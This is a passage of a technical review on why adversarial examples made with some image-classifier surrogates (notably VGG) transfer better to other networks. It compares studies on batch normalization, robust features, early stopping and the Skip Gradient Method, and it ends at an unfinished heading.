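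The perturbation budget makes all of these rates harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues also tested random noise that used no gradient. They moved every pixel value up or down by 25.5 and redrew the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. The resulting images fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. The average, 29.4%, is higher than VGG-16's predicted rate over the nine attacks. Across attacks, the Euclidean length of the perturbation had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate. A good part of these rates must therefore reflect how well each service copes with heavy noise, which has little to do with a surrogate's gradient.

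### Capacity and accuracy on ImageNet

Wu and Zhu reached a different conclusion about simplicity, using local targets and PyTorch's networks. They concluded that the best surrogates have low capacity, meaning few parameters or layers, and high test accuracy. This conclusion appears in both versions of their study, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) and *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020).

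By that rule the original VGG-16 should be a poor surrogate, since it has a huge number of parameters and modest accuracy. The VGGs in the main experiments were poor surrogates, but they were the versions with batch normalization. The table gives success rates in percent for I-FGSM with five steps and a budget of 15, on 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-16 with batch norm. | DenseNet-121 |
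| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 40.0 | 46.9 |
| VGG-16 with batch norm. | 26.1 | 11.1 | – | 16.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 57.8 | – |

ResNet-18 succeeded against DenseNet-121 almost three times as often as this VGG-16 did, although the two surrogates have nearly the same number of layers. The gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, which differ by 83 layers, was only 2.3 points.

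Wu and Zhu base their claim about capacity partly on a plot of test error against parameter count. In the half of the plot covering attacks on ResNet-152, they left out other ResNets so that similarity to the target within the same family wouldn't affect the results. Four DenseNets had success rates of 45 to 51% under I-FGSM, while the VGGs, AlexNet and SqueezeNet (a very small network) all stayed below 15%. The DenseNets are accurate and fairly small, as the theory says good surrogates should be. But they are also the only networks in this group with many skip connections, which ResNet-152 has too. Because all the strong surrogates came from one family, the plot can't show whether size, accuracy or design made them strong.

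Their experiments on depth are cleaner. On MNIST, small images of handwritten digits, they trained fully connected networks with 0, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers. FGSM attacks built on the network without hidden layers, a linear classifier, fooled the others on 63 to 64% of images. The rate fell with each increase in depth, to 29 to 31% for eight layers. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on ResNet-20 fooled a DenseNet on 71.6% of images and those built on ResNet-56 on only 40.3%, but ResNet-56 did slightly better than ResNet-44 against ResNet-20.

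On ImageNet the effect of depth was smaller and depended on the target. With 100 steps of I-FGSM, ResNet-34 was a better surrogate than ResNet-152 against VGG-19 with batch normalization (49.1% vs. 42.9%), but slightly worse against DenseNet-121 (51.5% vs. 52.5%).

### Can similarity explain one-way transfer?

The VGG row in the table above shows much lower fooling rates than the VGG column. Images perturbed on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-16 57.8% of the time, while images perturbed on VGG-16 fooled DenseNet-121 16.8% of the time. The 2018 comparison found a similar imbalance between VGG-16 and Inception-v2, but there VGG-16 was the better surrogate.

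Wu and Zhu use this asymmetry to argue against a popular explanation of transfer, that perturbations transfer between networks because their decision boundaries, the lines where one predicted label changes to another, are similar. Liu and colleagues had suggested this after plotting the boundaries of several networks. But if network A's boundary resembles network B's, then B's resembles A's equally, so similarity can't explain why transfer works in one direction and fails in the other.

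The premise is right, but the argument leaves out the target's own weakness. A formula from Demontis and colleagues shows how the two combine. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance ε (in Euclidean length) along the loss gradient g_A of surrogate A. If the loss of target B is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

Δ(A→B) = ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

where ‖g_B‖ is the length of B's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. In the other direction,

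Δ(B→A) = ε · ‖g_A‖ · cos θ

The angle between the two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate. But if B's gradient is three times as long as A's, the attack from A to B raises the loss three times as much as the reverse attack. Asymmetric transfer is therefore compatible with gradient similarity explaining much of the transfer.

Wu and Zhu's figures allow a rough test of whether the asymmetry comes from differences between targets. If each success rate were the product of a symmetric similarity and the weakness of the target, multiplying the rates around a triangle of three networks would give the same result in either direction. From ResNet-101 to VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 and back, the product is 0.400 × 0.168 × 0.507 = 0.034. In reverse, it is 0.469 × 0.578 × 0.111 = 0.030. With ResNet-18 in place of ResNet-101, the products are 0.055 and 0.074. Success rates aren't loss increases,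 so exact agreement would be surprising, but these gaps are small compared with the more than threefold difference between the two directions for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. Most of the asymmetry in this table could come from some targets being easier to fool than others.

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, corrected directly for how easily each target is fooled. For 48 ImageNet networks, they measured how far an image had to move in the surrogate's direction before the target misclassified it. They then placed that distance on a scale between the distances needed by an attack with full access to the target and by one that can only query it. Even on this scale, one surrogate worked well against every target and another worked poorly against all of them.

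In the formula, ‖g_B‖ is the same for any two surrogates attacking the same target, so it drops out when they are compared. VGG-16's lead over other surrogates on a fixed set of targets therefore can't come from those targets being weak. Asymmetry in transfer between VGG and another network is poor evidence about VGG's merits, because only comparisons within a column, where the target is the same, count.

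### Depth, parameter count and accuracy as explanations

Parameter count is the easiest explanation to reject. Smaller networks aren't consistently better surrogates, since VGG-16 is large and works well as one. Larger networks aren't either, since AlexNet, with about 60 million parameters, did not beat the DenseNets in 2018. Counting only VGG-16's 15 million convolutional weights does little to support the small-network explanation, because DenseNet-121 has 8 million parameters in total and was still a weaker surrogate in that comparison.

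Low accuracy doesn't seem to help by itself. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, LeNet, a small early network with 76.9% accuracy, fooled a DenseNet on 28.7% of images, while a ResNet-20 with 92.4% accuracy fooled it on 71.6%. But high accuracy alone doesn't make a surrogate good either. Mao and colleagues found that ImageNet weights raised their ResNets' accuracy by about five points but lowered the misclassification rate on the services by 1.8 points. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) used surrogates from partway through training, and the resulting perturbations transferred better than those from the best earlier attack by seven to ten points.

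The training method can also affect how well a surrogate works, even when its depth and size stay fixed. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared ordinary networks with versions of the same architectures trained on adversarial examples. With a perturbation budget of 16, ordinary targets kept 32.9% accuracy on images perturbed using the ordinary surrogates and 26.6% on those perturbed using the adversarially trained ones. None of the networks was a VGG, but the result makes it unlikely that depth and parameter count alone determine how well a surrogate works.

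Of depth, size and accuracy, depth is the most plausible explanation for VGG's strength as a surrogate, because very deep networks were worse surrogates in several of these experiments. Depth might explain part of VGG-16's lead over ResNet-152, but it can't explain much more. AlexNet and VGG-F are shallower than VGG-16 and transferred worse, and VGG-11 and VGG-13 did no better than VGG-19 on the commercial services.

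VGG-16 with batch normalization is the hardest case for all three explanations. It has the same depth as the original VGG-16, almost exactly the same number of parameters and an accuracy two points higher, yet it was the weakest surrogate in the table above. The original was among the strongest in 2018. The two results come from different studies with different weights and budgets, so they suggest that batch normalization matters but don't prove it.

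## Removing batch normalization from VGG-19 and ResNet-50

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021) compared surrogate networks with and without batch normalization. On ImageNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 both made better surrogates without it. Under I-FGSM, images perturbed on VGG-19 with batch normalization fooled six targets 51.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.5% for VGG-19 without it. For ResNet-50, the averages were 74.2% with batch normalization and 90.3% without.

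The lack of batch normalization is therefore probably one reason the original VGG transfers well. But ResNet-50 beat VGG-19 both with and without batch normalization, which doesn't fit the 2018 ranking. Benz and colleagues think removing it helps because normalization makes a network rely more on "non-robust" features, and perturbations of those features transfer less well.

### Robust and non-robust features

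The definitions come from earlier work. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it points to the right class on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker adds the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

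A useful feature is non-robust if no such γ exists. In a made-up example, one feature averages 0.5 in the right direction and an attacker can lower that by 0.2, which leaves 0.3, so the feature is robust. Another averages 0.1 and the attacker can lower it by 0.4, which leaves −0.3. This second feature is non-robust because it helps with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

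A simple explanation for transfer is that networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that flips one of these features in the surrogate also misleads the target.

Benz and colleagues also claim that robust features transfer better. A feature that counts as robust under a small perturbation budget can still be altered under a larger one. They measured robustness with pixel changes of at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, while transfer attacks often allow 16, which is enough to alter many features that survive a change of 1. If most networks share these features, perturbations made with a surrogate that relies on them would work on many networks. Benz and colleagues inferred this partly from the fact that robust networks are better starting points for learning new tasks, and their transfer results are the main test of it.

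### Accuracy under direct attack

Robust accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly when the attacker uses that network's own gradients. Benz and colleagues measured it with 20-step attacks under two limits. The first capped the perturbation's Euclidean length at 0.25 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or an average change of about 0.16 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. The second capped the change to any pixel value at 1 on that scale.

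| Network on ImageNet | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, length 0.25 | Robust accuracy, change of at most 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with batch norm. | 74.2% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| VGG-19 without | 72.4% | 16.5% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 with batch norm. | 76.5% | 19.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 without | 71.6% | 28.0% | 2.2% |

Batch normalization raised ordinary accuracy and lowered robust accuracy in both networks, so the extra features the networks learn with it seem to be mostly non-robust. The original VGG-19 still gets nearly everything wrong after a change of 1 per pixel value, so it must also depend heavily on non-robust features, though less than the version with batch normalization.

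Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) had already found this drop in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. In PyTorch's VGGs with 11 to 19 layers, top-5 accuracy under attack was 8.5 to 11 points lower with batch normalization. In 8-layer VGGs they trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 52.9% without batch normalization and 35.7% with it. The higher learning rate usually used with batch normalization doesn't seem to explain the CIFAR-10 gap, which appeared when both versions trained at the same rate and didn't close at a higher one.

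The size of the effect varies a lot. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that attack success rates were only 0.63 points higher with PGD and 1.80 points higher with C&W on VGGs with batch normalization than on those without it.

Other kinds of normalization also lower robust accuracy. Layer, group and instance normalization rescale activations with statistics from a single image instead of a batch. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust accuracy at length 0.25 was 28.0% without normalization, 20.3% with group, 19.5% with batch, 17.4% with layer and 13.7% with instance normalization. So the mixing of information between images in a batch isn't what causes the drop.

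Benz and colleagues also cite results under random noise, which they think mainly destroys non-robust features. Without normalization, their VGG-16 handled noise better but fog and altered contrast worse. Galloway and colleagues found the same effect of noise on CIFAR-10, where a 13-layer VGG kept 64.5% accuracy under Gaussian noise without batch normalization and 43.6% with it. In their ImageNet tests, however, batch normalization raised accuracy under noise. The top-5 accuracy of PyTorch's VGG-19 was 64.9% without it and 68.8% with it, and VGG-16 gained almost five points. The noise argument therefore seems weak for ImageNet, where VGG's advantage as a surrogate was most surprising.

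### Local input gradient similarity

Robust accuracy depends both on how many useful features a network has learned and on how robust they are. A network that classifies nothing correctly has a robust accuracy of zero even if its features barely react to perturbations. To separate the two, Benz and colleagues introduced local input gradient similarity, or LIGS:

LIGS = E[ (g · g′) / (‖g‖ · ‖g′‖) ], with g = ∇ₓl(x, y) and g′ = ∇ₓl(x + ν, y)

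Here l is the loss, ν is a small random change to the image, and the expression inside the brackets is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at the original and changed images. By default, ν is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. For an image with two pixels, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the second gradient were (−4, 3), the cosine would be 0. A LIGS near 1 means the loss is close to linear around the image.

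In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LIGS fell during training and was lower with batch normalization throughout. The gap also appeared when ν was uniform noise or an FGSM or PGD perturbation. Adversarial training kept LIGS close to 1 with or without batch normalization. When Benz and colleagues added LIGS to the training objective, robust accuracy rose a lot and ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

Most other design choices, including width, depth, the optimizer, weight decay and the learning rate, changed the final LIGS only slightly. Skip connections made almost no difference in a 20-layer ResNet, and in a 56-layer one they mattered only early in training.

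LIGS may not measure the robustness of features, although Benz and colleagues define it that way. A two-class linear classifier has a LIGS of exactly 1 because its loss gradient always points along the same line, yet Goodfellow and colleagues showed that tiny changes to the input can fool it. High LIGS and robust features go together in the networks tested, but high LIGS doesn't imply robust features.

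LIGS may also affect transfer independently of features, because I-FGSM makes larger changes when gradient signs are steady. Part of the gain from removing normalization could therefore come from larger perturbations. Benz and colleagues don't report perturbation sizes, so it's hard to say how much.

The supplement to the preprint, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), reports that on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, VGG-16 kept 51.3% accuracy under FGSM with batch normalization and only 23.3% without it, the reverse of the result for 20-step attacks. FGSM extrapolates from a single gradient, so it does badly when the gradient soon changes direction. This may explain why the original VGGs had their clearest lead under FGSM in the work of Liu and colleagues and in the attacks on commercial services, since a single step on a network without normalization wastes less of the budget.

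### Training on one kind of feature

Benz and colleagues then trained networks on artificial versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. To build the robust version, they changed images until the images produced the same activations in an adversarially trained network as real photographs of a class. For the non-robust version, they perturbed photographs until an ordinary network classified them as a randomly chosen class, then labelled them with that class. A photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog", and only the perturbation predicts that label.

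A ResNet-18 trained on the robust version reached a LIGS above 0.9. On the non-robust version, the network with batch normalization stayed at chance accuracy (10% for ten classes) for about 25 epochs, then began to learn, and its LIGS dropped steeply. Without batch normalization, it never got above chance.

In a third dataset, each image had the robust features of one class but the non-robust features and label of the class before it in the list. In CIFAR-10, "bird" comes just before "cat", so an image might look like a cat but carry the perturbation for "bird" and the label "bird". A network that learned the robust features from this dataset would call an ordinary photograph of a cat a bird, while one that learned the non-robust features would correctly call it a cat.

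With batch normalization, ResNet-18 first learned the robust features. Its accuracy measured against those features reached about 80% within a few epochs and then fell sharply, while its accuracy measured against the non-robust features rose slowly and overtook it. Without batch normalization, the network relied on the robust features throughout.

These are the most direct tests of the claim, but they probably exaggerate the difference. A dataset with only non-robust features is hard to learn, and networks without normalization are harder to train in general, so their failure to learn it could be an ordinary training failure. On real photographs, networks without normalization do learn non-robust features, as their low robust accuracy shows.

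Another experiment in the supplement avoids some of this problem. Benz and colleagues extracted a dataset from each of several VGG-16s, designed to hold only the features that network used, and trained the other versions on it. A VGG-16 with layer normalization reached 79.4% accuracy when trained on features from the network without normalization, and 59.4% on features from the network with batch normalization. With group normalization, the figures were 73.3% and 54.4%. Each comparison uses the same learning network, so how easily that network trains can't explain the gap. When the source networks were adversarially trained, features from the network with batch normalization gave slightly higher accuracy instead.

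### The ImageNet transfer results

The table gives the I-FGSM success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Average, all six | Average, last three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with batch norm. | 47.3 | 32.3 | 100 | 49.5 | 58.8 | 20.1 | 51.3 | 42.8 |
| VGG-19 without | 65.4 | 48.1 | 98.0 | 65.7 | 77.6 | 32.1 | 64.5 | 58.5 |
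| ResNet-50 with batch norm. | 100 | 86.2 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 73.4 | 34.2 | 74.2 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50 without | 98.6 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 72.1 | 90.3 | 86.9 |

The paper's six-target averages favour ResNet-50 because two of the targets are ResNets and only one is a VGG. The scores of 100 suggest that the VGG-19 and ResNet-50 targets are the same networks as the surrogates with batch normalization, in which case the attacker already had the target's weights. The last column averages only DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, which belong to neither family.

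On those three targets, removing batch normalization added almost 16 points for VGG-19 and 24 for ResNet-50. For VGG-19 the gain must come from the trained weights, since the two versions have effectively the same architecture at attack time.

The gain also suggests that a surrogate need not resemble its targets. DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 all use batch normalization, yet attacks made on surrogates without it fool them more often. Removing normalization lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about five points but made it a much better surrogate.

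VGG-19 trails ResNet-50 even in the comparison that should suit it best. In the 2018 pairing, a VGG without batch normalization and a ResNet with it, VGG-19 gets 58.5% and ResNet-50 gets 62.6%. When both networks have normalization, VGG-19 trails by about 20 points, so removing its normalization closes most of the gap. When neither network has normalization, ResNet-50 leads by 28 points.

The normalized ResNet-50's four-point lead comes from one target, DenseNet-121, which it fooled 80.1% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the original VGG-19. The two were two points apart on Inception-v3, and VGG-19 was four points better on MobileNet-v2. A study of the same networks with a different mix of targets could easily find VGG-19 slightly ahead.

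Benz and colleagues repeated the test with three stronger variants of I-FGSM. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation. TI-FGSM blurs the gradient, which approximates averaging the gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image. The table gives averages over the same three outside targets.

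| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | TI-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 with batch norm. | 42.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| VGG-19 without | 58.5 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-50 with batch norm. | 62.6 | 74.2 | 84.1 | 66.6 |
| ResNet-50 without | 86.9 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 89.3 |

The four surrogates rank in the same order under every attack. The gap between the original VGG-19 and the normalized ResNet-50 is 3 to 5 points, except under DI-FGSM, where it grows to 18. DI-FGSM's random resizing helped the normalized ResNet-50 far more than the original VGG-19, so the choice of attack can matter as much as the choice between these two networks.

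The paper doesn't appear to state the perturbation budget for these attacks. The normalized VGG-19 fooled DenseNet-121 about three times as often as Wu and Zhu's normalized VGG-16 did, so the attack settings were probably more generous or the images easier. The ranking could be different at a smaller budget.

### The same test on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results are much more like the 2018 ranking. Benz and colleagues trained the networks themselves with the same recipe and compared VGG-16 with ResNet-18, which has nearly the same depth. Only two of the six targets, AlexNet and DenseNet, are outside both families, since two of the others are ResNet variants.

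| Surrogate | AlexNet | DenseNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 with batch norm. | 28.7 | 81.7 |
| VGG-16 without | 39.5 | 98.0 |
| ResNet-18 with batch norm. | 24.7 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-18 without | 41.5 | 98.3 |

The VGG-16 without normalization beat the normalized ResNet-18 by 15 points on AlexNet and 18 on DenseNet. The lead vanished when neither network had normalization. From these results alone, it would be reasonable to conclude that VGG is a good surrogate simply because it lacks batch normalization.

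Two things limit that conclusion. Rates of 98% on DenseNet leave little room for the two architectures to differ, although AlexNet is far from that ceiling and shows the same near-tie. Transfer is also generally much easier on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Still, this comparison is cleaner than the ImageNet one because the networks are much closer in depth and training recipe.

AlexNet also lacks batch normalization, but it was a weaker surrogate than VGG in 2018. In the tests by Galloway and colleagues, it kept the highest top-5 accuracy under attack of all the ImageNet networks, at 39.1%. Neither a lack of batch normalization nor high robust accuracy is enough to make a good surrogate.

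### Surrogates from adversarial training and early stopping

If robust features make perturbations transfer, other ways of giving a surrogate more robust features should also improve transfer. Benz and colleagues tried two such methods.

Under I-FGSM, adversarial training improved ResNet-50 as a surrogate more than removing batch normalization did. The adversarially trained network fooled the three outside targets on 97.7% of images, compared with 86.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 without batch normalization and 62.6% for one with it. Under DI-FGSM, the ordinary network without batch normalization did about as well as the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had batch normalization, so normalization doesn't prevent a network from being an excellent surrogate. That fits the LIGS results, in which batch normalization made no difference once training used perturbed images.

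The second was early stopping, which means using the surrogate's weights from partway through training. Networks seem to learn robust features first. This happened on the dataset with conflicting features, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 LIGS fell as training went on. A network from the middle of training should therefore have a higher proportion of robust features than the finished one. Benz and colleagues tested ResNet-18 surrogates from different epochs against five targets. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer rose steeply in the first epochs and then declined slowly.

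Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) confirmed the gain in *Going Further*. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 4 and ten target models, stopping early raised the success rate from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet. The best epoch came about one or two thirds of the way through training.

However, Gubri and colleagues rejected the explanation. If a network learns robust features first and non-robust ones later, an early surrogate should work best against targets that rely on robust features, and a fully trained one against targets that rely on non-robust features. They trained target networks on the artificial datasets for each kind of feature, attacked them from an ordinary ResNet-50 at every stage of training, and found that the same epoch worked best against all the targets.

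Their other test is less convincing. They trained surrogates on a robust and a non-robust dataset and found that early stopping helped both. But the non-robust dataset also contains robust features, according to Benz and colleagues, so a network could still learn those first and lose transferability later.

The result for the targets is harder to attribute to other causes. Gubri and colleagues think early stopping works because the weights then lie in a flatter region of the loss. If so, the ordering of features would matter little in early stopping, but that doesn't refute the claim about batch normalization, which they didn't test.

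Later work has used the gain without establishing its cause. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Models Training* (2025) attacks several checkpoints from one training run together, choosing those that have overfitted least, and reports better transfer than attacking a set of separately trained networks. The early-stopping experiments of Benz, Gubri and their colleagues used ResNets as surrogates, so they don't show whether the original VGG-19 would gain as much.

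### Differences between the two networks

The comparison within each architecture is fairly well controlled, but VGG-19 and ResNet-50 differ in several ways that could each explain ResNet-50's lead. ResNet-50 has skip connections, 50 layers instead of 19, and no large fully connected layers. The VGG weights came from PyTorch, while Benz and colleagues trained the ImageNet ResNets themselves with the settings of He and colleagues. The table has only one network per row, so chance differences between training runs could also matter.

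Across the four ImageNet networks, transfer to the three outside targets follows the same order as robust accuracy against perturbations of length 0.25. The normalized VGG-19 is lowest on both measures, followed by the original VGG-19, the normalized ResNet-50 and the ResNet-50 without normalization. This fits the feature account and would explain why the original VGG-19 transfers less well than the normalized ResNet-50. But four networks are a small sample, and the order doesn't hold when each pixel value can change by at most 1. Under that limit, the original VGG-19 and the ResNet-50 without normalization both have a robust accuracy of 2.2%.

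Skip connections are the hardest of these differences to judge. Apart from the adversarially trained models, the best surrogate in the ImageNet table has skip connections but no normalization, so skip connections don't prevent good transfer. Their small effect on LIGS suggests that they don't change feature robustness much. But Benz and colleagues measured that effect on small CIFAR-10 networks, and they didn't run transfer attacks from a ResNet without its skip connections.

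## Skip connections and the path of the gradient in ResNets

In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), a different team from Wu and Zhu, attacked ResNets and DenseNets while weakening the gradient that flows back through the residual modules. A larger share of the gradient then came through the skip connections, and the resulting images transferred much better. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, success against VGG-19 rose from 45.0% to 79.9%.

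The gain Wu and colleagues found came from steering the gradient along the skip connections, which an attacker can't do on a VGG because it has no residual modules. If anything, this suggests that skip connections help a surrogate. Their absence would explain why VGG makes a good surrogate only if skip connections made a surrogate worse when the attacker computes the gradient in the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and most of the indirect evidence is against it.

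### How a ResNet's gradient splits into paths

A ResNet block adds its input to the output of its residual module:

zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + fᵢ₊₁(zᵢ)

If the input changes slightly, the output changes by 1 + fᵢ₊₁′ times as much. The 1 comes from the skip connection and fᵢ₊₁′ is the derivative of the residual module. (The z's are really large arrays, so f′ is a matrix and the 1 is an identity matrix, but the structure is the same.) For three blocks in a row, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss ℓ as

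∂ℓ/∂z₀ = ∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′ + f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′ + f₃′f₂′f₁′

Each term is one path from the loss back to the input. At every block, the path either takes the skip connection or goes through the residual module. The number of paths doubles with each block, so ResNet-18, with 8 blocks, has 256 paths, and ResNet-152, with 50 blocks, has about 10¹⁵.

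The gradient through three residual blocks is (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′), where fᵢ′ is the derivative of block i's residual function and each 1 comes from a skip connection. In a plain network like VGG, each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, so the gradient is just f₃′f₂′f₁′.

The formula is slightly idealized, because in the original ResNet a ReLU follows each addition and the skip connection contains a small convolution wherever the grid changes size. Neither detail affects the argument much.

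### The decay factor

Wu and colleagues call their attack the Skip Gradient Method, or SGM. It multiplies the gradient by a number γ between 0 and 1 each time it passes back through a residual module:

∂ℓ/∂z₃ · (1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′)

A path through k residual modules therefore keeps only γᵏ of its original weight, while the path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The forward pass doesn't change, so the surrogate's prediction and loss stay the same. The attacker can use the altered gradient in FGSM, I-FGSM or any other gradient attack without extra computation.

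In a made-up example with three blocks, let f₁′ = 0.4, f₂′ = −3 and f₃′ = 0.5, and let ∂ℓ/∂z₃ = 1. The ordinary gradient is 1.4 × (−2) × 1.5 = −4.2. The table shows how much the paths of each length contribute to this gradient, and how those contributions change with two values of γ.

| Residual modules on the path | Number of paths | γ = 1 (ordinary gradient) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
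| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2.1 | −1.05 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.5 | −0.625 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Total | 8 | −4.2 | −0.75 | 0.475 |

With γ = 0.5 the gradient shrinks but stays negative, so a sign attack moves the pixel the same way as before. With γ = 0.2 the gradient turns positive and the pixel moves in the opposite direction. SGM can therefore change the direction each pixel moves as well as the size of its gradient, although the algebra doesn't show that the new direction transfers better.

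In a plain network with the same three derivatives, the gradient is −0.6, and the decay factor would change it to γ³ × (−0.6). This is negative for every positive γ, so FGSM and I-FGSM would produce the same image with or without the decay. SGM has no effect on a VGG surrogate because the gradient has no second path to take.

### The experiment on ResNet-18

The idea for SGM came from a small experiment. Wu and colleagues ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 16, using 5,000 ImageNet validation images, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a VGG-19 with batch normalization. At each of the last three blocks, they sent the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module.

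Skipping the last two residual modules raised the success rate on VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. The path through all three residual modules had the lowest success rate. This path most resembles a plain network, so the result counts against explaining VGG's strength by its lack of skip connections. But the comparison is only approximate, because a residual module learns to correct its input, whereas a VGG layer has to pass on everything that later layers need.

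Removing residual gradients helps only up to a point. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), several of whom were on the 2020 team, note that attack success falls if all of the gradient goes through the skip connections, because too little information about the input is left.

### Transfer from ResNets and DenseNets

For the main experiments, Wu and colleagues used five ResNets and three DenseNets as surrogates and chose 5,000 images that all eight classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16, and the basic attack was PGD with ten steps of size 2. They ran each attack five times from different random starts, using one set of weights per architecture, and the results mostly varied by less than a point.

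The first test used Inception-v3 as the target and γ = 0.5 for every surrogate. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogate | PGD | PGD with SGM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9 | 60.5 |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

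Wu and colleagues conclude that networks with more skip connections produce adversarial images that transfer better, especially with SGM. The rates in the SGM column fit this conclusion within each family. The ResNets' rates in the PGD column barely do, staying between 22.8% and 26.6% even though ResNet-152 has more than six times as many blocks as ResNet-18. Depth also rises with the number of skip connections, so the table can't separate their effects.

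The next table covers the strongest surrogate from each family and all seven targets with ordinary training. γ was 0.2 for ResNet-152 and 0.5 for DenseNet-201. SENet-154 is a deep network with skip connections that also learns to reweight its channels. Inception-ResNet-v2 combines Inception's parallel branches with skip connections.

| Surrogate and attack | VGG-19 with batch norm. | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
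| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 45.0 | – | 51.5 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 21.0 | 19.1 |
| ResNet-152, SGM | 79.9 | – | 81.6 | 61.8 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 45.4 |
| DenseNet-201, PGD | 57.6 | 59.8 | – | 39.8 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 25.9 |
| DenseNet-201, SGM | 82.7 | 86.7 | – | 72.0 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 55.0 |

SGM added between 25 and 35 points for every surrogate-target pair. The gain against VGG-19 was about as large as the gain against targets with skip connections, so the benefit of the skip gradient isn't specific to targets built like the surrogate.

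With stronger decay, ResNet-152's success rate against Inception-v3 rose from 26.6% with the ordinary gradient to 44.8% with γ = 0.5 and 57.2% with γ = 0.2. For DenseNets the best value was around 0.5, and transfer got worse below that. The best γ depended on the surrogate and hardly at all on the target, so an attacker can tune it against another network they already have.

SGM also beat the other attacks that Wu and colleagues ran from these two surrogates. With ResNet-152 against VGG-19, MI-FGSM reached 65.4% and DI-FGSM 74.0%. With DenseNet-201 against VGG-19, adding SGM to the combination of MI and DI raised success from 87.2% to 93.0%. Adversarially trained targets were harder to fool. With ResNet-152 against one such Inception-v3, SGM raised success from 12.5% to 31.6%, but TI, which blurs the gradient, reached 45.4% on its own.

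Most of SGM's advantage must come from the direction of its perturbations rather than their size. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for MI-FGSM. SGM changed images about a fifth more than PGD did, which may account for a few points of the gain, but MI-FGSM changed them much more than SGM and transferred less well.

### What the result implies for VGG

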